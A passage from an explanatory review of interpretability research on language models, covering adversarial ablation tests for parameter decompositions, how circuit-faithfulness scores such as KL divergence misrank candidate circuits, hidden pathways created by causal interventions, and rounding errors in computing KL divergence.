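where $V_c$ is the direction that part $c$ reads, $U_c$ is the direction it writes, and $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays in full. A part with an importance of 0 can stay, go, or stay in part, depending on $r_c$. The KL divergence between the original output and the altered one should be low for every choice of the $r$ values.

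It is impossible to try every choice of values, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) picked them at random in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that random choices can greatly underestimate the worst case. Their method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore adds an adversary, a search that adjusts the values to make the KL divergence as high as possible.

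The stricter requirement also rules out a lookup table made of weights, with a separate set of weights for each training input that gives the right output on that input alone. If the test keeps only the set for the current input and removes the others, the table has a KL divergence of zero, even though it has nothing to do with how the model works. If any combination of the other sets can stay, they interfere with the output and the table fails. For the same reason, explanations that pass the stricter test can be combined, so the parts needed for one input and those needed for another should work together on both.

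An adversary with complete freedom would reject good explanations too. Suppose that 100 unused parts each add a small amount of noise to the model's preference between two answers, half +0.1 and half −0.1, so that the total is zero. Choosing the $r$ values at random would typically shift the preference by about 0.3, but an adversary could shift it by 5 by removing only the negative ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same choice for a whole batch of inputs. The noise differs between inputs, so a choice that makes it add up on one input will do little on most others. A real mistake in the decomposition should show up on many inputs. Using one choice for the whole batch also matches how people would use the parts. Someone who removes every part a model uses for biology wants the model to work normally on other subjects, and won't care much about one strange input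 where the removal happens to line up with the noise.

The method decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 were important at any one position. Randomly ablating the unimportant parts raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model reached after 27% of its training compute. Keeping only the important parts gave a loss of 2.94 to 3.02, depending on the cutoff for importance, which the original model reached after about 8–12% of its training compute.

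The adversary did far more damage, and the damage grew as it searched for longer:

| Steps in the adversary's search | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

So the decomposition doesn't meet its own requirement, even when the adversary is restricted. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much more robustness is achievable, though they don't think perfect robustness is desirable, and nobody yet has a rule for how much is enough.

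### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the parts to find circuits for single predictions. After "The princess lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of parts that would still predict "her". The search kept six parts when they removed all the others, and 150 when they used random and adversarial ablation on the parts left out.

| Treatment of the parts left out | Probability of "her", 6 parts | Probability of "her", 150 parts |
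|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Ablated at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Ablated by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit's results are excellent in every row except the last. Random ablation didn't reveal the problem, and a search that used only random ablation found a 14-part circuit that also failed badly against the adversary. A new prompt might not have revealed it either, since the same six parts also predicted "her" after "The lady lost".

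The small circuit reflects part of how the full model works. Its six parts correspond almost exactly to the strongest contributors in the larger circuit's two main routes. One route carries information about gender from "princess", and the other detects that a verb like "lost" may precede a pronoun. Removing just one of the six from the full model changed its top prediction to "his". The small circuit lacks everything that suppresses other answers, but this doesn't matter when the sources of those answers are also removed.

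Even the larger circuit doesn't match the full model. Its probability for "her" is far above the model's 0.586 in the first two rows and below it in the third. The search rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than agreement with the full model, so a circuit could improve its score by giving "her" a higher probability than the model does.

The adversary's result here is also somewhat doubtful. Having to make the same choice for every input doesn't restrict the adversary when there is only one prompt, so it may have partly exploited noise.

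Another example makes it unlikely that noise is the whole explanation. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues' larger circuit for this prediction includes parts of one attention layer's output. When they removed those parts from the full model, the probability fell to 0.015. When they removed them from the circuit with everything else removed, it stayed at about 1, which would suggest that those parts were irrelevant. With adversarial ablation of everything else, it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the full model.

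Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a large share of published circuits have the same fault, because most search methods never test the removed parts in other combinations. Their evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, but it agrees with the pruning results from a different kind of model.

### Circuits that beat random ones

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a copying task in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, and the model had to supply the target. The researchers extracted 75 circuits, using sets of words that differed in how common they were in the training data.

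The search method ACDC goes through a model's connections and drops each one if resampling its signal changes the output by less than a set amount of KL divergence. This gives some protection against cancellation. In the example with 2, 5 and −5, ACDC would keep both the 5 and the −5, because dropping either one alone changes the output.

Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit did better than all 100 of its random sets. Removing a circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to less than half a percent in the other six.

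The comparison shows that not just any set of connections of that size would work. But it is a weak test, because the researchers drew the random connections from the whole model without requiring them to join up. In the largest model, the circuits kept about 2.8% of the connections, and a random set of that size would contain all three connections of a particular three-step route only about once in 45,000 tries.

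The random sets were also chosen without a search. The circuit for choosing between "is" and "when" would presumably beat 100 random sets of 30 nodes as well, because the search selected its nodes for that task. Researchers could measure how much the search itself contributes by running it on a nonsense task or an untrained network and checking how good a circuit it finds.

The comparison also can't identify a single circuit as the model's own, since very different circuits passed it. In the largest model, two circuits extracted from equally common words shared on average only 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either. Makou and colleagues argue that the differences are mostly by-products of the search. When they repeated the extraction, connections found for only one group of words rarely reappeared. Adding those connections to a shared core helped with other groups 81–97% as much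 as with their own. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another, and confirmed by ablation that copying and recall used different components. The tests correctly showed that the circuits for the two cues differed both in what they did and in which connections they contained.

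The scores depended heavily on what counted as part of a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit includes any of them. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the connections the search selected, and hid most of the differences between circuits.

Most of these circuits worked on words that weren't used to extract them, unlike many of the circuits for the task with two names. Changing how common the words are doesn't change the copying rule, so a circuit that copies should keep working. But when both names have the same gender, two rules that had always given the same answer give different ones. A circuit can therefore pass a test on new inputs because it follows the right rule, or because the new inputs don't distinguish that rule from the wrong one.

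## Whether the scores put competing circuits in the right order

The same search method can return different circuits for the same task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) examines how this happens when researchers draw new prompts from the same dataset or reword the task. Different methods also return different circuits, so researchers often have several candidates and usually choose the one with the best faithfulness score. This works only if the score ranks the candidates correctly.

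### Searching and judging by the same measure

Automated searches depend on such a measure to find a circuit. ACDC uses KL divergence to decide which connections to drop. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, with two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps between the corrupted prompt and the original. Both can measure the effect as a KL divergence or a difference between logits. Researchers then judge the finished circuit by the same sort of measure, so a better search won't help if the measure is misleading.

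Two methods can also differ in ways that the score doesn't reflect. Wu and colleagues propose a variant of EAP-IG that weights each gradient by how much the connection's signal changes at that step, whereas EAP-IG weights all steps equally. The variant's circuits overlapped from one sample of prompts to the next at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more. But the two methods' circuits had similar faithfulness scores, so comparing scores alone wouldn't favor the more stable method.

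The order can also depend on the mix of prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in a task about singular and plural verbs. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. The search may have produced some of this difference, as Makou and colleagues found for common and rare words. If the difference is real, an average score over both groups could put either group's circuit first, depending on how many prompts come from each.

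Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's score depends on the ablation used. That would be tolerable if changing the ablation raised or lowered all the scores together without changing their order.

### Pairs of circuits of equal size

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the order directly by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size for the same task. They scored both circuits by KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts. On another 100 prompts, always using resampling ablation, they measured how often each circuit's top answer matched the full model's. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better KL score matched the full model less often.

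Four of the 14 tasks use ordinary trained language models for which other researchers had published circuits. These are the John and Mary sentences, completing a span of years with a later year (Greater-Than), completing Python documentation (Docstring), and spelling out acronyms. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that contain circuits specified in advance.

To test the score without a search, Geng and colleagues edited the published circuits. They replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of a circuit with the same number of components from elsewhere in the model, then compared the edited circuits with one another. The table gives the share of pairs that KL misranked. The numbers in brackets show how much agreement is lost on average, in percentage points, by choosing the circuit with the better KL score in those pairs.

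| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

With resampling, KL misranks far fewer pairs of circuits than the roughly half expected by chance, and its mistakes usually lose little agreement. In the InterpBench models, its error rate with resampling ranged from 0.7% to 16.3%. With zero ablation on Greater-Than, KL does slightly worse than chance, and choosing the circuit it ranks higher loses a quarter of the possible agreement on average.

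KL sometimes ranks circuits more reliably with zero ablation than with mean ablation. When Geng and colleagues compared the edited John and Mary circuits with the published one, KL misranked 33.9% of the pairs with mean ablation and only 3.9% with zero ablation. The failures with mean ablation were concentrated among small and moderate edits. KL misranked 25 of 30 edited circuits against the original when 5% of the connections were swapped, but none when 50% were swapped.

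They then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask optimisation method called Edge-SP 30 times each on every task, and took from each run a circuit of the same size as the published one. These are the results for the four language-model tasks together, comparing only circuits that the same method had found for the same task:

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
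| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With resampling, the rates are two to five times as high as for most of the edited circuits, but the losses are small. The edited circuits probably had lower rates because they varied more in quality. On the John and Mary task, their average agreement fell from 99% after a single swap to 48% after the largest swap, so many of the pairs were easy to rank. The averages for the four search methods were all between 86% and 98%. KL can evidently be used to distinguish a working circuit from a broken one, but it is much less dependable for choosing among circuits that work about equally well.

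Changing the formula made little difference. With resampling, KL misranked 18.0% of the pairs of discovered circuits shared by all the scores, compared with 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference. Across the three ablations, all three formulas ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%), but the loss was five points or more in only 144 of these.

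### Two measures of behaviour

Agreement on new prompts is itself a measure of output fidelity, so it can't establish mechanistic faithfulness. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the scores misrank circuits by behaviour. When a pair is misranked, two behavioural measures rank its circuits differently, and the one based on top answers isn't always the better guide.

Suppose that the full model chooses between two answers, A and B, and slightly favours A:

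| | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL from full model | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.55 | 0.45 | | A |
| Circuit 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.007 | B |
| Circuit 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.406 | A |

Circuit 1's probabilities are almost identical to the full model's, but the small difference changes its answer. Circuit 2 gives the same answer as the full model, but with more confidence. If all the prompts were like this one, Geng and colleagues would count the pair as misranked, although most people would probably say that KL ranked the circuits correctly.

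Some of the 13–24% are also likely to be pairs with no real difference in quality, separated only by chance. Each agreement figure comes from 100 prompts, each run with replacement signals from three other prompts, so one percentage point is three answers out of 300. If two circuits each had a 5% chance of missing any given answer, independently of each other, chance alone would typically separate them by about five answers, or nearly two points. Circuits from the same method probably miss many of the same answers, which would make the gap smaller. But the average losses for discovered circuits with resampling were only 0.9 to 2.0 points, and Geng and colleagues counted every difference, however small.

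Ties, by contrast, lower the misranking rates, because Geng and colleagues keep tied pairs in the total, where they can't count as misranked. For EAP-IG on the InterpBench models the rate was only 2.5%, but on seven of the ten tasks its circuits agreed with the full model every time. Those circuits were tied, so KL couldn't misrank them, and the low rate doesn't show that KL ranks circuits well.

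The results on two of the language-model tasks need separate caution. On Greater-Than, the agreement figure is task accuracy, because any later year counts as correct even if the full model would have chosen another. The 53.4% therefore comes from comparing how closely circuits resemble the model with how well they do the task. On Docstring, even the published circuit matches the full model on only 34% of answers, so the comparisons are between circuits that all fail to reproduce most of the model's behaviour.

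A more basic problem is that the agreement figure always comes from resampling. When KL with zero ablation ranks the circuits differently from resampling, the difference doesn't show which ablation is right. If Geng and colleagues had measured agreement with zero ablation instead, many of the errors in the right-hand columns would have moved to the left.

The InterpBench models offer a partial answer because their circuits are known. The known circuit agrees with the full model on at least 97.3% of answers, so no other circuit can agree five points more often. The known circuit must therefore have the higher agreement whenever it differs by at least five points from an edited circuit, which lacks part of the real mechanism. In 1,769 such comparisons, KL wrongly gave the edited circuit the better score 364 times with zero ablation, once with mean ablation and never with resampling.

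That result is good evidence against relying on zero ablation in models of this kind, and it comes much closer to testing mechanistic faithfulness than the headline rates do. It is also reassuring about resampling, but only to a degree. The edited circuits were random variations on the known circuit, and every case counted behaved noticeably worse than it did, so the count excludes any wrong circuit that behaved just as well.

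### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion. Replacing the signals outside a circuit is supposed to isolate the circuit, but the components inside it still take input from those signals, so they compute from inputs that the full model would not have given them. A circuit can then get a good score because it tolerates the replacements.

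For example, suppose a component adds 2 to a model's preference for the right answer, but only when a signal from elsewhere in the model equals 1, as it does on every prompt. One circuit includes this component but not the source of the signal. Another circuit of the same size instead includes a weaker component that adds 0.8 without needing the signal. Resampling replaces the signal with its value on another prompt, which is also 1, so the first circuit adds 2 and scores higher. Zero ablation sets the signal to 0, so the first circuit adds nothing and the second scores higher.

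It is debatable whether zero ablation gives the wrong result here. The first circuit contains the model's main component but is incomplete, because that component can't work without the supporting signal. Someone who wants a circuit to include everything the task requires could reasonably score it lower. Geng and colleagues suggest that future methods should record which outside signals a circuit depends on and test whether the sources of those signals belong in the circuit. That seems better than letting the choice of ablation decide whether they belong.

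To test their explanation, they selected 100 pairs of circuits from the earlier searches that KL had ranked in the wrong order on both sets of prompts. The better circuit in each pair led by at least half a point. They then put the full model's signals back into some of the connections outside the circuits and recalculated KL. They chose these connections at random, in groups that feed the same component, and tried ten selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A pair counted as repaired if any one selection reversed the order on both the validation prompts and the held-out prompts.

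This corrected the order of 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that KL had misranked with resampling. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, typically the outside inputs to a single component.

The result clearly shows that the order can depend on a few outside signals, but it is weaker evidence that restoring them corrects a distortion. Each pair gets up to 50 attempts, so even if each independent attempt had only a 5% chance of reversing the wrong order, about 92% of the pairs would end up in the correct order. The requirement that a selection also work on new prompts rules out flukes that depend on particular prompts, but a change of context might reorder two similar circuits consistently without being an improvement. Applying the same procedure to correctly ranked pairs would help to separate these possibilities. If it put most of them in the wrong order,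 the restored context would be no better than the original one.

The larger restorations are also hard to interpret because, as more of the original signals return, both circuits get closer to the full model and the comparison depends on the few connections that still carry replacements. The repairs at the 5% level are more convincing because nearly all of the original ablation remains in place. Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a new score, since the restored signals may give a circuit information it would never have computed itself.

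Isolating a circuit without distorting its inputs is still an open problem. Bushnaq and colleagues test the parts outside a circuit in many combinations, which at least makes it harder for a circuit to score well just because it suits one particular replacement.

### Pathways that are normally silent

Resampling uses only values that the model produces, but it can combine them in ways that the model never does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometrical example. Suppose that a layer's activations always lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre.

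Grant and colleagues found such departures in three common kinds of intervention: adding the average difference in activations between two classes of input, replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping directions found by a version of distributed alignment search. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than samples of natural activations were from each other.

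A departure can be harmless, for example if it moves along a direction that later layers don't use, or if it changes only the size of a number and a later layer uses only its sign. But a change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter the steps in between, which is misleading if the claim is about those steps rather than just the output.

The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but start to affect the output after an intervention. They illustrate this with a small network that classifies an input as A if the sum of three units is above zero, and as B otherwise. The intervention takes the activations for the two B inputs and adds the average difference between A and B:

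| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second example, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds on both B inputs, so a researcher would conclude that they had found how the network represents the difference between A and B. But for the first B input, the new answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, so the intervention succeeds through a path the network never normally uses.

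An intervention can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a separate context signal that can produce a third answer, C. After the change to the first B input, unit 3 pushes towards C as well as A. The answer then becomes C when the context signal is above 0.75, whereas the signal normally has to reach at least 1 to produce C. Below 0.75 the answer is still A, so a test with only weak context signals would miss the problem.

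The concern goes back at least to 2023, when Makelov and colleagues studied interventions on chosen directions in a model's activations. According to Grant and colleagues, this work showed that an intervention can change the output by moving the activations along dormant directions, in which they don't vary between inputs. Any such movement takes the model outside its natural range.

Context distortion can therefore raise a circuit's score as well as lower it. A replaced signal might activate a normally inactive unit in the circuit that pushes towards the right answer, and the score would then reflect something the circuit doesn't do in the full model. Recording which units are active in each run would catch the simplest cases, and Grant and colleagues recommend a check of this kind.

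They also propose a penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. Distributed alignment search learns which directions to swap, and each swap is meant to give a variable a certain value. The penalty compares the altered activation with the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought altered activations closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. On artificial data, a version applied only to the learned directions reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions it found also worked better on classes left out of training.

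The penalty treats harmless and harmful departures alike, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell them apart. The more selective version has been tested only in simple artificial settings. It is also hard to apply to circuit scores, because it works by influencing the directions the method learns. A finished circuit already determines which connections to replace, so the penalty would have nothing to adjust.

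### Small effects and near-certain answers

The normalised faithfulness score misranks some circuits because it divides a circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so small errors can produce extreme scores when the full model's effect is close to zero. Suppose that switching from the corrupted prompt to the original changes the full model's preference by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. The circuit scores 21, where 1 is perfect, although it is off by only 0.2. If the full model's preference changes by 0.8 on another prompt and the circuit's by 0.4, the score is 0.5, which is much closer to 1 even though the error is twice as large.

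Wu and colleagues found this pattern in real circuits. They measure how far the score is from 1, so 0 is perfect. On one prompt, the distance was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections but around 80 for a larger circuit. Scores tended to be worst on prompts where the full model's own effect was small, even though the actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. An average over prompts can therefore depend heavily on a few where the model has little effect. Wu and colleagues argue that little can be learned about the circuit from such scores, and recommend more leniency towards these prompts.

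KL divergence can be unstable when the full model is nearly certain of its answers. If the model is certain of the right answer, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that the circuit gives that answer. Lowering that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the divergence, from 6.9 to 13.8 nats, even though the circuit almost never gives the right answer in either case. A circuit that is perfect on 99 of 100 prompts but gives the right answer a probability of one in a million on the other has an average divergence of 0.138 nats. A circuit that is perfect on 98 prompts and gives the right answer a probability of 0.05 on the other two averages only 0.06, so it would rank higher despite making more mistakes.

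Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ran into a related problem when they studied whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. They blocked the answer's access to the prompt or to the reasoning and measured the KL divergence from the normal answer. In a model trained to repair code, whose answers were nearly certain, the effect of blocking the prompt varied with the exact level of certainty, so it was hard to tell how much the model relied on the prompt.

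Another of Jia and colleagues' KL measures put two models in the opposite order from the one they expected. When a misleading hint changed its answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, as judged by four other language models. Blocking the written reasoning should therefore have changed Qwen's answers more than DeepSeek's, but by this measure it changed them less. Acknowledging a hint isn't the same as relying on the written reasoning, so the judges' order may not be the true one either. Jia and colleagues nevertheless adopted gradient-based measures as their main ones because these gave the expected order and varied more smoothly. Their results are about written reasoning, so they only suggest what might happen with circuits.

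### Rounding errors in KL divergence

A KL divergence can never be negative, but the software that calculates it often returns negative numbers. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, trace these errors to rounding. Suppose that a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each, and removing a connection changes them to 0.5001 and 0.4999. The usual formula adds two terms:

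$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.5001} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.4999} \approx -0.00009999 + 0.00010001 = 0.00000002$$

The terms nearly cancel, and each is about 5,000 times as large as the total. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding can change the total by about its own size.

Most connections in a model have very little effect on any one task, so a search that scores them one at a time produces many tiny divergences. Yang and colleagues scored 32,477 connections in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task and compared the results with a more precise calculation from the same logits. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%. In 32-bit arithmetic, 19.3% of the scores were wrong, including 1,449 that were negative. The ranking barely changed, and the top 1,000 connections were the same, because the errors affected scores below about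 one in a million. The errors would matter mainly to a search that used a very low threshold.

Researchers often use 16-bit arithmetic to save memory and time, but it makes the ranking less accurate. For the same task and model, 81.4% of the scores were wrong and the rank correlation with the precise scores fell to 0.74, though 96% of the top 1,000 were still correct. In the larger GPT-2 medium, where typical effects are smaller, the correlation was 0.47 and only 38% of the top 1,000 were correct. The share of wrong scores is a poor guide to how much the ranking changes. On Greater-Than, only 6.8% of the 16-bit scores were wrong, but so many of those were important that 30% of the top 1,000 changed.

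Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can't explain most of the misranking that Geng and colleagues found. In the misranked pairs of edited language-model circuits, the KL scores with resampling typically differed by 0.07 nats, which is tens of thousands of times larger than the scores that rounding affects. Rounding is more of a problem when choosing connections than when comparing finished circuits.

In 16-bit arithmetic, KL can also come out as infinite. The smallest positive number the format can hold is about 0.00000006, so much smaller probabilities round to zero. If the altered model gives a token a probability of zero and the original doesn't, the formula divides by zero. Yang and colleagues saw this when they compared a language model with compressed copies of itself. About 38% of the probabilities rounded to zero, and one of PyTorch's standard functions returned an infinite divergence for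 at least 97% of tokens.

Setting negative values to zero, the usual advice, leaves the positive errors in place. Yang and colleagues instead calculate the divergence directly from the logits, using a formula whose terms are never negative. For the circuit tasks, this left at most 0.02% of the 16-bit scores wrong and restored the rankings almost completely. The formula can't undo rounding that happened while the model was computing the logits.
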